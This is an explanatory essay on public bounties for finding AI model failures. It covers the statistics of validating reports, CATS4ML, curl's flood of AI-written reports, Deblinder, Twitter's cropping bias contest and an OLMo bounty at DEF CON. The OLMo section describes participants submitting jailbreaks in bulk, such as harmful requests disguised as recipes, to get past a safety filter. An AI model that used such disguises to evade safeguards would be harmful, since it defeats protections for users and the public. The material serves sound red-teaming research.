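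The 50% condition saves engineers from investigating failures they can't reproduce, but it also excludes some serious ones. An attack that works one time in ten doesn't qualify, although an attacker who reached 1,000 agents would succeed with about 100 of them. The announcement doesn't set a number of trials, which matters near the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten tries, and so appearing to qualify.

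The demand for a specific remedy is a bigger obstacle for someone looking for blind spots. The usual remedy for a model that mislabels white dogs is to collect more pictures and retrain it, and an outsider can't tell whether that will work. A chatbot that gives confident but wrong answers to one kind of medical question could harm users directly, but this failure doesn't fit the listed categories, and the finder may also have no discrete fix to propose. The programme mainly rewards people for finding ways to attack or misuse OpenAI's products, and it might only occasionally pay for an ordinary user's discovery that a model is wrong.

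The rewards also favour conventional security work. OpenAI's safety programme pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations for fixing them. OpenAI decides the amount at its discretion. It had already raised the top reward in its separate security programme from $20,000 to $100,000, as it announced in *Security on the path to AGI*. It has since added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Someone who had the skills for both programmes and cared only about money would spend most of their time on security.

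One of OpenAI's new bonuses multiplies the reward for a high-quality report. OpenAI reasons that a reliable demonstration isolates the fault and shows engineers when it occurs and what damage it can do. This is worth paying for because the engineers would otherwise have to do that work themselves. A bounty for blind spots could also pay extra for a description of the kind of input that fails, with examples on which the model succeeds for comparison. OpenAI also introduced a five-level loyalty scheme, which gives experienced finders a reason to return, and separate bonuses for testing new features.

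Few results have been published. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month. Calculating a yield would also require the number of reports OpenAI received or the hours finders spent, and the figure doesn't cover the safety programme. Twitter offered a bounty in 2021 for finding bias in its cropping software, and Park and colleagues list Google, Apple and Hugging Face among the companies that have explored ways to involve a wider range of people in testing.

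### Access, legal risk and secrecy

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but a tester acting in good faith can look much like an attacker because both deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The company may suspend the tester's account or, in a serious case, take legal action. A safe harbour is a company's promise to do neither if testers follow published rules. Without one, cautious people will stay away, and those who do find something may not say how they found it. An organiser should state which systems people may test, what they must not touch and what to do if they find somebody's private data.

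A company can permit testing only of its own systems, but an AI agent may visit a shop's website or open a file on another company's service, which have their own rules. OpenAI's programme accepts reports about MCP, a standard way to connect a model to outside tools, but requires testers to comply with the terms of any third party involved. An outside tester may therefore need permission from several companies to examine a failure that an ordinary user could run into by accident.

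Some companies let only vetted people run their most sensitive tests. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced a private programme to test its models' protections against biological misuse, offering $50,000 for complete success in bypassing them. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to justify here because publishing a working method could help someone do serious harm.

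Requiring the finder to stay silent would be harder to justify for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Users would want to know which questions to avoid, and other developers would want to check whether their own models have the same fault. Both would depend on the company to warn them.

Software companies have an established way to handle this conflict for security flaws. Under the policy OpenAI follows, a confirmed vulnerability gets a number in a public catalogue, but the entry stays closed until the company discloses the flaw. OpenAI then publishes the details and credits the finder on request. Flaws in a model's behaviour fit this system less well, since there may be no single fault to number and no clear date when it can be called fixed. One alternative is to correct what the public knows about the model. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a 2024 bounty on the open model OLMo in which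 the organisers paid finders who showed that the model's documentation needed to change.

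## Checking that a reported failure is real

Before a company pays a finder or warns its users, someone has to confirm that the model was wrong. A finder reports a failure when their judgement differs from the model's, and either may be wrong. An organiser who rewards disagreement with the model will therefore collect the finders' mistakes as well as the model's, even if every finder is honest.

### Mistakes that look like discoveries

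In an invented example, a finder labels 10,000 inputs in a two-class task and gets 5% of them wrong. The finder's errors are independent of the model's, meaning the finder is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the model is. Every input on which their labels differ is an apparent failure. When both are wrong, their labels match because there are only two classes, so nobody notices the model's error.

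| | Model errs on 30% | Model errs on 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, finder right | 2,850 | 285 |
| Model right, finder wrong | 350 | 485 |
| Apparent failures | 3,200 | 770 |
| Share that are the finder's mistakes | 11% | 63% |

The finder is equally careful in both columns. The better model simply makes fewer real errors for the finder to report, while the finder's own slips are as common as ever. If the model's error rate is m and the finder's is f, then

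share of apparent failures that are the finder's mistakes = f(1 − m) ÷ [f(1 − m) + m(1 − f)].

If the finder and the model make mistakes equally often, half of the reported failures are false. A finder who makes more mistakes than the model will report more false failures than real ones. Any test made of questions that models got wrong has the same problem, because this selection also favors questions with wrong answer keys. Experts have disputed some of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, one of the best known of these tests.

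Real finders don't label inputs at random, and many see the model's answer before they submit. A careful finder who notices that the model disagrees with their label may check it again and catch their own mistake. But the finder earns a bonus only if the model is wrong, which gives them a reason not to check too closely.

Suppose three people, each with the same 5% error rate, label all 10,000 inputs and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them make the same mistake, which happens on 0.7% of inputs. For the better model, majority labeling yields 298 real failures and 70 false ones, so the false share falls from 63% to 19%.

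That takes 30,000 labels. Letting the finder search alone and having three validators check only the 770 reports takes 2,310. This also works better, because a false report is accepted only if the finder and at least two validators all get the same input wrong. About 283 real failures and 4 false ones remain, so just over 1% of the accepted reports are false.

### Inputs that people read differently

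These calculations assume that people's errors are independent. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) explains when this is reasonable. When errors are occasional random slips, people rarely slip on the same input, so a majority vote removes most of the errors. But people who share a bias will make the same error, and the vote can then make matters worse. For example, if 70% of people would misread an instruction, one validator has a 70% chance of being wrong, but a majority of three has a 78% chance.

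Ambiguous inputs can do similar damage even if people have no shared bias. If people in the example instead never make mistakes on 90% of inputs, but give the answer the organiser intended only half the time on the other 10%, which are ambiguous, their average error rate is still 5%. If the model errs on 3% of each kind, the finder still reports 285 real failures and 485 false ones. But every false report now concerns an ambiguous input, and the three validators will uphold half of them. That leaves about 278 real failures and 243 false ones, so 47% of the "confirmed" failures are false, compared with 1% before. Using nine validators instead of three would not help, because each would still give the intended answer only half the time on these inputs.

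Pradhan and colleagues distinguish difficult cases, which an expert can settle, from ambiguous ones, which even an expert can't settle because the instructions don't cover them. In their example, "Is there a dog in this image?", whether a wolf or a wax model of a dog should count depends on what the organiser wants the labels for. Someone training a self-driving car cares about animals to avoid, while a shop's search engine might need to find toy dogs too. A vote will show the most common interpretation, which may not be the one the organiser needs.

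Their remedy is to look for ambiguous cases before the labelling starts. Workers search the internet for pictures that the instructions don't clearly cover, and the organiser decides how to label some of them and adds these decisions to the instructions. In experiments on Mechanical Turk, this made the labels more accurate, and workers did better with these examples than with randomly chosen ones. The organiser of a bounty could also publish such decisions, so that both finders and validators know whether a wax dog counts.

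### Ten people and 14,000 submissions

In 2021, Aroyo and Paritosh announced Google's CATS4ML challenge (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning). Entrants searched a public collection of about 9 million photographs, most of whose labels had been assigned by a machine and never checked. They looked for pictures where the machine had wrongly applied or left out one of 23 labels, such as "bird", "muffin" or "physician". Aroyo and Paritosh explain that a submission scored only if human raters disagreed with the average score from several models, so entrants needed other people's agreement, as in several of the games described earlier.

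*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten people submitted more than 14,000 pairs of an image and a label. The researchers removed invalid entries and duplicates, which left 10,668 pairs. Duplicates made up 22% of the valid entries.

Nineteen paid raters in the United States, India and Canada then judged whether the label in each pair applied, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". For 8,326 pairs on which people had disagreed with a model or with one another, 14 different raters answered a second question, described below. The team called a verdict clear if at least 66% of the answers agreed. Over both rounds, the raters gave a clear "yes" to 40.3% of the pairs, a clear "no" to 21.2%, and no clear verdict on 38.5%.

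| Label | Pairs | Clear yes | Clear no | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2,781 | 1,305 | 43 | 1,433 (52%) |
| Chopsticks | 877 | 108 | 702 | 67 (8%) |
| Muffin | 539 | 19 | 428 | 92 (17%) |
| Coach | 215 | 9 | 19 | 187 (87%) |

People had more trouble with birds than with muffins, apparently because the pictures included paintings of birds, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. In one case, most American raters said "yes" to "bird", most Canadian raters said "no", and all the Indian raters were unsure. A rule on whether drawings and roast chickens count as birds would probably have settled many of these cases.

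A photograph of people in white coats may not show whether they are physicians, and no ruling would settle the question. A model that confidently calls them physicians is arguably overconfident, but no validator can confirm that it is wrong. An organiser could leave such pictures out of the error count and keep them separately as evidence about the model's confidence.

### How many of the finds were real

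Parrish and colleagues ran six image classifiers on the 6,564 pairs with a clear verdict. At least one model was wrong on 72.8% of them, and all six were wrong on 710 pairs, or 10.8%. The owner of one deployed model would want the yield for a single model. Based on the full breakdown, that averages 35% of the clear pairs, or 22% of all the unique pairs submitted.

All six models were unreleased versions of a single design, so they probably shared many weaknesses. They date from 2015 to 2022, and current models may do much better. The figures also count wrong answers regardless of how confident the model was, so some of the finds may be known unknowns, although the challenge was meant to collect confident errors.

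The second group of raters also chose reasons for the models' errors from a list. For the 710 pairs that fooled every model, at least a quarter of the raters gave these reasons:

- the picture showed something that looked similar, such as a bat for "bird" (55% of pairs);
- it showed the right thing in an unusual form (33%);
- the background was misleading (30%).

In Parrish and colleagues' breakdown, a pair could have more than one reason for the error. An unusual form was the most common reason, at 38%, and visual similarity came third, at 23%. They call visual similarity the most frequent cause of error, which is true among the pairs that fooled five or all six models, but not overall. All of these reasons are judgements by eye, since nobody changed a background to see whether the model's answer changed.

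The first group said whether the label applied, while the second group saw the machine's answer and said whether it was correct. After the team converted the answers to the same form, the two groups' verdicts differed on 35.8% of the 8,326 pairs. Parrish and colleagues take this as evidence that small changes to a labelling task can alter its results.

The figure doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the second round also had different raters, none of them in Canada, who had read definitions of the possible errors. Some verdicts would also have changed by chance. If 70% of all possible raters would say "yes" to a picture, then with 19 raters in one round and 14 in the next, its verdict would differ between rounds about 47% of the time, even if the question stayed the same. Only 15 pairs switched between a clear "yes" and a clear "no". The rest moved into or out of the unclear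 group, which suggests that many were already near the 66% line.

The ambiguity doesn't seem to have come from a desire for prize money, since Android Police reported that there were no prizes, although Google would name a winner. Paritosh (2021) writes in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* that the challenge gave people an incentive to find misclassified images, presumably meaning points and recognition. Because a confirmed error earned points and a bad submission had no stated penalty, entrants had good reason to submit anything that might score. The ten entrants averaged about 1,400 submissions each, so they can't have thought for long about many of them.

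Google paid for more than 300,000 individual ratings across two rounds to check reported failures, or over 400 for each of the 710 pairs that fooled every model. The team wanted to study disagreement, and a company that only needed to confirm failures could have used far fewer.

### A checking procedure

An organiser can avoid many of these problems by deciding how to check reports before inviting any:

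1. Run the reported input to confirm that the model really produces the claimed output. For a classifier, this takes a moment and needs no judgement.
2. Ask two validators to judge the case separately, without seeing the finder's argument or each other's answers. Bring in a third if they disagree. With independent 5% error rates, this gives the same verdicts as a panel of three but needs only about 2.1 judgements per report.
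3. Let validators answer "unsure", and pay them the same for it. Send unsure cases to somebody with the relevant knowledge, or amend the instructions if they don't cover the case.
4. Withhold the model's answer, and mix the reported inputs with ordinary ones.
5. Tell the finder the verdict and the reason, and allow an appeal to people who took no part in the first decision.

Without an "unsure" option, validators who can't tell have to guess, and their guesses look the same as firm judgements. In CATS4ML, "unsure" was the most common first-round answer for 2,039 pairs, about a fifth of the total. But "unsure" is also the easiest answer for a lazy validator. An organiser can check for this by slipping in a few cases with obvious answers.

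Withholding the model's answer prevents validators from deferring to it, as Park and colleagues' testers often did with their AI assistant. It can also prevent the opposite bias, where validators expect the model to be wrong because they know that every item is an alleged failure. In a two-class task, validators who see the model's answer can also work out what the finder claimed. CATS4ML handled this well in its first round by sending the pictures through a general labelling system, where the raters were also doing other work.

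Validators have to see the output of a chatbot or an image generator, because the output is what they judge. The organiser can still hide which system produced it and whether anyone reported it, and can include outputs that nobody reported.

A deployed model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the organiser should run a reported prompt more than once. A finder who shows one bad reply may have asked once or a hundred times. The organiser should choose the number of runs in advance, start a fresh conversation for each, and use the same model version and settings as the finder. The finder's original output should not count towards the failure rate, because the finder picked it for being bad.

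Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice one time in ten when given a certain prompt. There is a 12% chance that it gives none in 20 runs, so a clean result doesn't refute the report. After 20 runs with no failures, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 14%. It is more useful to record "two failures in 20 runs" than "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The organiser can decide separately how rare a failure has to be before it can be ignored, since one in 20 is far too many if the failure is a wrong drug dose.

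Appeals exist mainly for finders who know more than the validators. In the Singapore challenge, a panel unfamiliar with local names would have outvoted the tester who reported the stereotype about the three prisoners. On appeal, the tester could explain the names and the organiser could find someone to check the explanation. But if appeals are free, finders who lose will appeal routinely, so an organiser might limit how many unsuccessful appeals each person may bring.

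### The cost of bad reports: curl

Checking takes time, even when a report turns out to be worthless. The clearest account of this burden comes from ordinary software. A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. From 2019, people who found security flaws in it could earn a bounty through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes.

By October 2024, the project had received 477 reports. According to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), a post on curl founder Daniel Stenberg's blog, 15.4% of them described real vulnerabilities and another 19.4% described bugs unrelated to security. The remaining 65.3% were neither, except for one report that the team was still assessing. So even in the good years, the maintainers read six or seven reports for each vulnerability.

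The share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025, so the maintainers had to read at least 20 reports to find each one. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimates that about a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless reports written by language models. He suspected that AI was involved in many of the others.

Each report also took longer to judge. Stenberg told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that bad reports used to be easy to spot but had become long, detailed and plausible. When he asked a question, some reporters pasted it into a chatbot and sent back its answer. In one 16-hour period he received seven reports, and none identified a vulnerability. He ended the bounty in January 2026.

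The problem was the time maintainers spent checking false reports, not the bounty money. By mid-2025 the programme had paid just over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each, and it paid nothing for false reports. But when a language model can write a report in a minute, even a small chance of $1,100 is worth the effort.

*High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the confirmed share back at 15–16% by April 2026 and declared the slop problem over. Ending the bounty may not fully explain the recovery. curl had paid bounties for years without such trouble, so payment alone can't explain the flood, and the AI tools that people used to find flaws had also improved. When somebody asked on social media why the reports had become better, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly that curl's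 experience "looks meaningfully different" from that of many other programmes, though his company has an interest in saying so. He added that open-source projects tend to have small teams and little to filter reports before they arrive.

Better reports didn't reduce the work either. The project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and the confirmed share was roughly three times as high, so it had about six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. In July 2026, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief at returning to neglected parts of the program. A company that invites the public to test its model could face the same problem if finders' tools improve faster than its ability to check and fix the reported failures.

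### What carries over to models

Here too, a report takes less effort to write than to check, and paying only for confirmed failures has the same weakness. It protects the organiser's prize money, but validators must still spend time checking false reports. The rule deters careless finders only if each submission takes them some effort, and language models have removed most of that effort for anyone who submits text.

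curl's middle category has a counterpart too. Nearly a fifth of its earlier reports described a genuine bug that was outside the bounty's purpose. A finder may likewise report a real error that the model made with low confidence, or an isolated mistake that belongs to no blind spot. Somebody has to check such reports before setting them aside, and an organiser may want to keep them.

Other parts of the comparison fail. A false report about curl may describe a flaw that doesn't exist, and a maintainer may need to study the code before finding that out. If someone falsely reports that a classifier labels a certain picture as a cat, the organiser finds out as soon as they run the classifier on that picture. Running the model exposes invented behaviour with little effort, though a chatbot has to be run repeatedly. It doesn't catch reports in which the model behaves as described but the finder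 is wrong to object. The arithmetic at the start of this section is about those reports, and a language model could produce them in bulk as easily as it produced slop for curl.

Validators are also easier to find for some reports than for others. Few people know curl well enough to judge a report about it, but almost anyone can say whether a picture shows a muffin, so an organiser can hire more people to check simple cases like that. Checking a model's medical advice requires scarce experts, and a flood of plausible complaints could overwhelm them much as it did curl's maintainers.

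When a finder submits in bulk, the organiser can also save time by checking a random 30 of the submissions and reading the rest only if at least one is real. If 15% of the submissions are real, the finder has a better than 99% chance of passing. If only 5% are real, the chance is 79%, so the rule mostly rejects people who submit almost nothing of value. But it would reject about three-quarters of finders with one real failure in every 100 submissions, and that failure might be one that nobody else has found.

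## From single failures to a description of the blind spot

A confirmed report shows that the model was wrong about one input. To warn users or collect better training data, a developer also needs to know which other inputs the model will get wrong. The developer has to describe the kind of input, such as "dogs on sofas", and test whether the model fails more often on inputs that fit the description.

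### Testing a proposed blind spot

The work has four steps:

1. Group the confirmed reports that look alike.
2. Write down what the members of a group share, precisely enough that someone who hasn't seen the model's answers can decide whether a new input fits.
3. Collect fresh inputs, some that fit the description and some that don't but are otherwise similar.
4. Run the model on all of them and compare the error rates.

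In a hypothetical example, validators have confirmed 40 reports of a pet classifier calling a dog a cat. The dog is on a sofa in 12 of the photographs, so the developer wonders whether the classifier associates sofas with cats. A colleague who can't see the classifier's answers collects 400 new indoor photographs of dogs, half of them on sofas.

| | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
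| Dog on a sofa | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Dog elsewhere indoors | 200 | 12 | 6% |

The gap is 12 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval is

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) = 0.12 ± 0.063,

or roughly 6 to 18 points. The classifier very probably does worse on sofas, but the developer can't yet say whether it does slightly worse or much worse. If its average confidence was 0.94 in both groups, the scores implied 12 errors in each. The standardized discovery ratio is then 3 for dogs on sofas and 1 for the others, so the classifier looks overconfident only about the sofas.

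The 40 original reports could not have shown whether the classifier fails more often on photographs with sofas. Every report is a failure, so the error rate among them is 100% with or without a sofa. Sofas appear in 30% of the reports, but a classifier with no sofa problem would produce the same figure if 30% of all the dog photographs that people submit show sofas.

A labelled test set also includes the classifier's successes, but it can mislead in a different way. Suppose the developer looks for patterns in one by checking 50 characteristics, each found in a separate group of 50 photographs, and the classifier's true error rate is 10% for every characteristic. There is still a 71% chance that at least one group will contain ten or more errors, which is at least double the true rate. If the developer then tests that characteristic on the same photographs, it will look like a blind spot.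 On 50 new photographs with that characteristic, the expected number of errors is 5.

The same caution applies when the developer refines a description. The developer might notice that 54 of the 200 new sofa pictures show a pale dog on a pale sofa, and that these account for 27 of the 36 errors. The error rate is 50% for these pictures and 6% for the other 146. This may well be a better description, but the developer found it in the new pictures, so testing it requires another batch. A developer who tests ten descriptions at once should also use wider intervals, because each test is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. A 99.5% interval for the sofas, which allows for ten tests, runs from 3 to 21 points.

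Even a clear difference doesn't identify the cause. People may photograph dogs on sofas in the evening, in poor light, and the light may be what confuses the classifier. This doesn't matter if the company only wants to warn users, since the classifier fails on those pictures either way, but it does matter if the company wants to fix the fault. If the light is the cause, training on more pictures of sofas in daylight would not help.

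### Deblinder: from complaints to hypotheses

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) presents Deblinder, a tool to help developers with these steps. It starts from failure reports, which are short texts in which people say how or why a model went wrong. The main test case was a classifier that judged, with more than 99% accuracy, whether a person in a headshot was wearing glasses. The team paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to explain three of the classifier's mistakes. The workers, who didn't have to find the mistakes themselves, wrote 163 reports.

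The best question to ask depends on the model. The team asked why a glasses detector was wrong, since anyone can see how it was wrong, but asked how a captioning program was wrong, since a caption can be wrong in many ways. "Frisbee" came up often in the 55 caption reports because the program described many standing dogs as holding a frisbee, whether or not they were.

Deblinder picks out key phrases from the reports and arranges them on a map. Common phrases are larger, and phrases with similar meanings, such as "frames" and "rims", appear close together. The developer groups related reports under a named hypothesis, and can then test it by searching the web for new pictures that fit and checking how often the model gets them right. The developer can also edit a picture, for example by darkening a pair of clear frames, and see whether the model's answer changes.

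Cabrera and colleagues explain why both tests are useful. Many people may blame clear frames for the mistakes they saw, but the classifier may do just as well on clear frames as on dark ones. They can't tell because nobody reported its successes. New pictures help address this by showing how often the classifier succeeds. The people in the reported pictures may also all have worn their glasses low on the face, and that may have caused the mistakes instead. Editing the pictures helps check whether the frames were the cause.

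Ten experienced practitioners tried Deblinder in sessions of up to an hour. Seven proposed that the classifier failed on thin, clear or absent rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected covered eyes. The team interprets this overlap as evidence that the tool brings out the most common patterns in a set of reports. But all ten had read the same 163 reports, so their agreement is weak evidence about the classifier itself. One participant hadn't realised that the reports covered only pictures the classifier got wrong.

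Participants were also unsure how specific to make their hypotheses. One hesitated between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face", and another began with a broad hypothesis and planned to narrow it if the tests didn't support it. Starting broad and narrowing later is sensible, provided that each narrower hypothesis is tested on new pictures.

Deblinder shows the classifier's accuracy on the new pictures, which the developer can compare with its overall accuracy. For the glasses detector, this comparison may overstate the effect of the frames, because the 99% figure comes from celebrity headshots and the classifier might do worse on any picture from the web. To check this, the developer would also need web pictures of people in ordinary glasses.

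The team did use a comparison group of this kind when it retrained the classifier. It added 673 web pictures, mostly of glasses with clear frames and covered faces, to one copy's training data, and 644 pictures from more general web searches to another's. The copy trained on pictures of the suspected blind spots did better at almost every size of training set, though its advantage shrank as the sets grew. This is decent evidence that the practitioners' ideas were right on the whole, but it can't show which ones, because the added pictures mixed clear frames with covered faces.

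The approach needs people who understand both the input and the output. Ordinary users can explain what is wrong with a caption, and radiologists could explain a model's error on an X-ray, but few people can look at a row of financial data and say why a model misjudged it.

### Twitter's contest: a preference in place of an error

A photograph has no correct crop, so a cropping program has no error rate to compare between groups. Twitter's program used a saliency model to predict which part of a picture people would look at first, and cropped around that point. After complaints in 2020 that the program had cut a Black man out of a picture, the company studied the model and confirmed that it did not treat all groups equally. Twitter (2021) then released the model and the cropping code to the public and offered prizes for finding harms that its own study had missed. The contest ran from 30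 July to 6 August 2021 and had four judges.

In Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, two employees write that the scoring rubric was the hardest part. It had to be concrete enough to compare entries and broad enough to cover harms that nobody at the company had thought of. Points varied by type of harm because the company wanted to draw attention to types that researchers had neglected, such as demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of a group. According to Tech Brew (2021), the score also depended on the damage done and the number of users affected. The rubric covered harms from ordinary pictures posted in good faith and harms that someone could cause deliberately with specially designed images. Judges graded entrants' code as well as their written case for why the problem mattered.

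The prizes came to $7,000. Telangana Today's *Twitter introduces algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) lists $3,500 for the winner, $1,000 for second place, $500 for third, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalisable entries.

The winner, a graduate student named Bogdan Kulynych, used software to generate realistic faces with different physical features and see which ones the model preferred (The Next Web, *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic*). He found that it favoured faces that looked slim, young and stereotypically feminine, with smooth skin of a light or warm colour. Twitter calls his method counterfactual because it shows what the model would have done if some feature of the picture had been different.

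One bad crop can't establish a preference like this. Two people in a photograph differ in where they stand, how the light falls on them and what they are wearing, and any of these might have determined the crop. Comparing two versions of the same face removes most of these differences. Suppose someone generates 20 faces, makes a younger version of each, and finds that the model selects the younger version in 17 pairs. If age made no difference, a result of 17 or more would happen about 0.1% of the time.

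Software that makes a face younger may also make it brighter or smoother, so a second kind of evidence is valuable alongside generated faces. The runner-up provided some by showing that the model rarely chose people with white hair in pictures of several faces. The third-placed entry found that the model favoured English over Arabic script in memes.

How the inputs were described mattered here too. *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* tested the model on photographs of household scenes and objects, using income labels to distinguish cheap from expensive. The model favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects. A test that treated "signs of wealth" as one category might have found no bias, because the two preferences could cancel out. Another study, *Auditing Saliency Cropping Algorithms*, tested the cropping programs of Twitter, Google and Apple on pictures made of three faces and found racial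 and gender biases in all of the programs.

The contest had low stakes for the company, which had begun reducing its use of automatic cropping that May. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* adds that anyone could already have tested the program by posting pictures from a dummy account, and that a test of the program that orders users' timelines would have been a different matter. It also criticises the contest for paying only the five winners.

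### Paying for a group and a better model

Panels of judges are slow. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a bounty that software can judge by itself. A finder submits two programs. One decides whether an input belongs to a certain group, and the other is a model that is supposed to do better on that group than the existing model does. The organiser's software checks the claim on held-out cases, which are labelled examples that the finder has never seen, and calculates

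gain = group's share of all cases × reduction in the group's error rate.

If a group makes up 5% of cases and its error rate falls from 30% to 18%, the overall error rate falls by 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. Among 10,000 held-out cases, 500 would belong to the group, and errors on them would fall by 60, from 150 to 90.

The organiser chooses ε, the size of gain that matters, and the software accepts an entry if its measured gain is at least three-quarters of ε. If ε is 0.4 points, the cut-off is 0.3, and the entry in the example passes. The cut-off is below ε because an entry's measured gain can differ from its true gain by chance. With enough held-out cases, the software will almost certainly accept every entry whose true gain is at least 0.4 points and reject every entry whose true gain is below 0.2.

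If finders could submit individual failures, they could pick unlucky cases that have nothing in common. A program that defines a group prevents this because it has to work on cases the finder hasn't seen. The other program, the better model, shows that improvement is possible. Without it, a finder could claim a bounty for "blurry photographs", on which perhaps no model could do well.

Once the software accepts an entry, it updates the system to send inputs in the group to the new model and all others to the old one. Each accepted entry lowers the overall error rate, which can't fall below zero, so a system that starts with 10% error and improves by at least 0.2 points each time can accept at most 50 entries. The organiser can also limit total payments by paying in proportion to the gain. At $1,000 per percentage point, the example entry would earn $600, and all the finders together could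 earn at most $10,000.

A later entry might undo an earlier improvement if the two groups overlap. The software therefore rechecks earlier groups after each update and returns a group to an older version of the system if that version did clearly better on it. The guarantee is weak for small groups, however. A group's error rate may exceed its lowest earlier value by up to ε divided by the group's share of cases. For a group with 5% of cases and an ε of 0.4 points, that is 8 points, so the error rate that the example brought down to 18% could rise back to 26% without breaking the guarantee.

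Reusing the same held-out cases creates another problem. If finders saw an exact score after each attempt, they could make small random changes, keep whatever raised the score, and end up with an entry that works only on those cases. Finders therefore see only whether the software accepted their entry. Since the number of acceptances is limited, most replies must be rejections, and the replies together reveal little about the held-out cases.

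As a result, the number of held-out cases needed rises only slowly with the number of submissions. By Globus-Harris and colleagues' formula, a million submissions require only about two-thirds more cases than a thousand do. They conclude that a relatively small set can support a very long-running bounty. The starting point is high, though. The formula is

cases needed = 65 × ln(2U ÷ δ) ÷ ε³,

where U is the number of submissions and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 submissions, a 5% risk and an ε of 0.4 points, it gives about 11 billion labelled cases. Even with an ε of 5 points, it gives 5.5 million. The formula covers the worst possible set of submissions, and a real contest could probably manage with far fewer cases, but an organiser with 10,000 of them can't claim the guarantee.

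In spring 2022, the researchers tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams, who looked for groups in US census data. To save time, they left out the control on reuse and showed students the error on the held-out cases after every attempt. They report informally that the best teams combined their own ideas about groups with automated searches and did better than teams that relied on automation alone.

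One of the most successful teams had 15 entries accepted and reduced the overall error rate from 27.96% to 16.68%. Nearly all of the improvement came from its first two entries, for men and then for women, which lowered the error rate to 16.98%. Those two groups cover everyone in the data, so the team had in effect replaced a weak model with a better one rather than found its blind spots. The other 13 entries, for groups such as retired people and estate agents, reduced the error rate by only another 0.3 points in total. Some of that reduction may have been luck, given that the students could see their scores.

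The last of those entries also shows that a group of cases can pass the test without helping anyone understand the fault. The team trained a program to predict the current model's mistakes and submitted the cases it picked out. The model's error rate on those cases fell from 56% to 32%, but nobody could say what they had in common. By the definition used here, that group is not a blind spot until somebody can describe it.

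The method also cannot find faults that the organiser has no data on, as Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge. Rare groups present almost the same problem, because correcting every error on one, such as the rare kind of hate speech in the earlier example, would produce a gain far below any practical threshold. An organiser could give serious failures more weight in the calculation, but somebody would have to set the weights.

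Few ordinary users could enter such a contest, because entrants must submit a working model. The researchers suggest an interface where a user marks examples of a failure and software tries to train both programs on those examples.

### Paying for changes to the documentation

Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so the Allen Institute for AI judged its language model OLMo against the model's own documentation. It invited people at DEF CON in August 2024 to find flaws, which *To Err is AI* defines as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The organisers had deliberately written claims that no model could meet. According to the documentation, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and a filter called WildGuard blocked the harmful ones. To succeed, a report had to present evidence of an important problem that contradicted the documentation.

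Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had set aside.

The judges rejected most reports at first, usually because they demonstrated a known type of failure once without showing that it was systematic. Many participants came from computer security, where one working attack proves that a hole exists. But a language model is expected to fail at some rate, and a single failure may be within that rate. For example, if the documentation says that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests, getting one request through doesn't contradict it. But if a finder writes 100 new requests of one kind, such as requests disguised as recipes, and 22 get through, the failure rate for that kind is probably between 15% and 31%, and the 5% implied by the documentation is wrong for that kind.

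Participants found the higher standard discouraging, so during the first day the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and kept $500 for systematic ones. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants. They could produce these in bulk, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them.

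One security engineer began by submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges turned them down. He then earned some rewards of $50 each, and was frustrated again when those ended. After several conversations with the judges, he produced systematic evidence and won two $500 rewards, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. The organisers believe he would have given up without the small rewards. They recommend recognising single failures in some way, with limits so that the rules don't become too permissive.

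Unlike most bounties, this one used software that recorded every prompt and reply, so a participant who reported five failures couldn't hide the 95 attempts on which the model had behaved well. But participants couldn't mark harmful replies in the software, so they had to describe their counts in the text of the report. The organisers consider a marking tool the most useful improvement they could make.

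Some reports were hard to judge even with good evidence. A reply might be harmful or useful depending on the user's intentions. A picture or description of a religious figure may be taboo in one country and welcome in another. The judges needed lawyers for some reports and had to look up chemical formulas for others. They suspect they coped only because the participants had such similar backgrounds, and that the general public would report on a much wider range of subjects.

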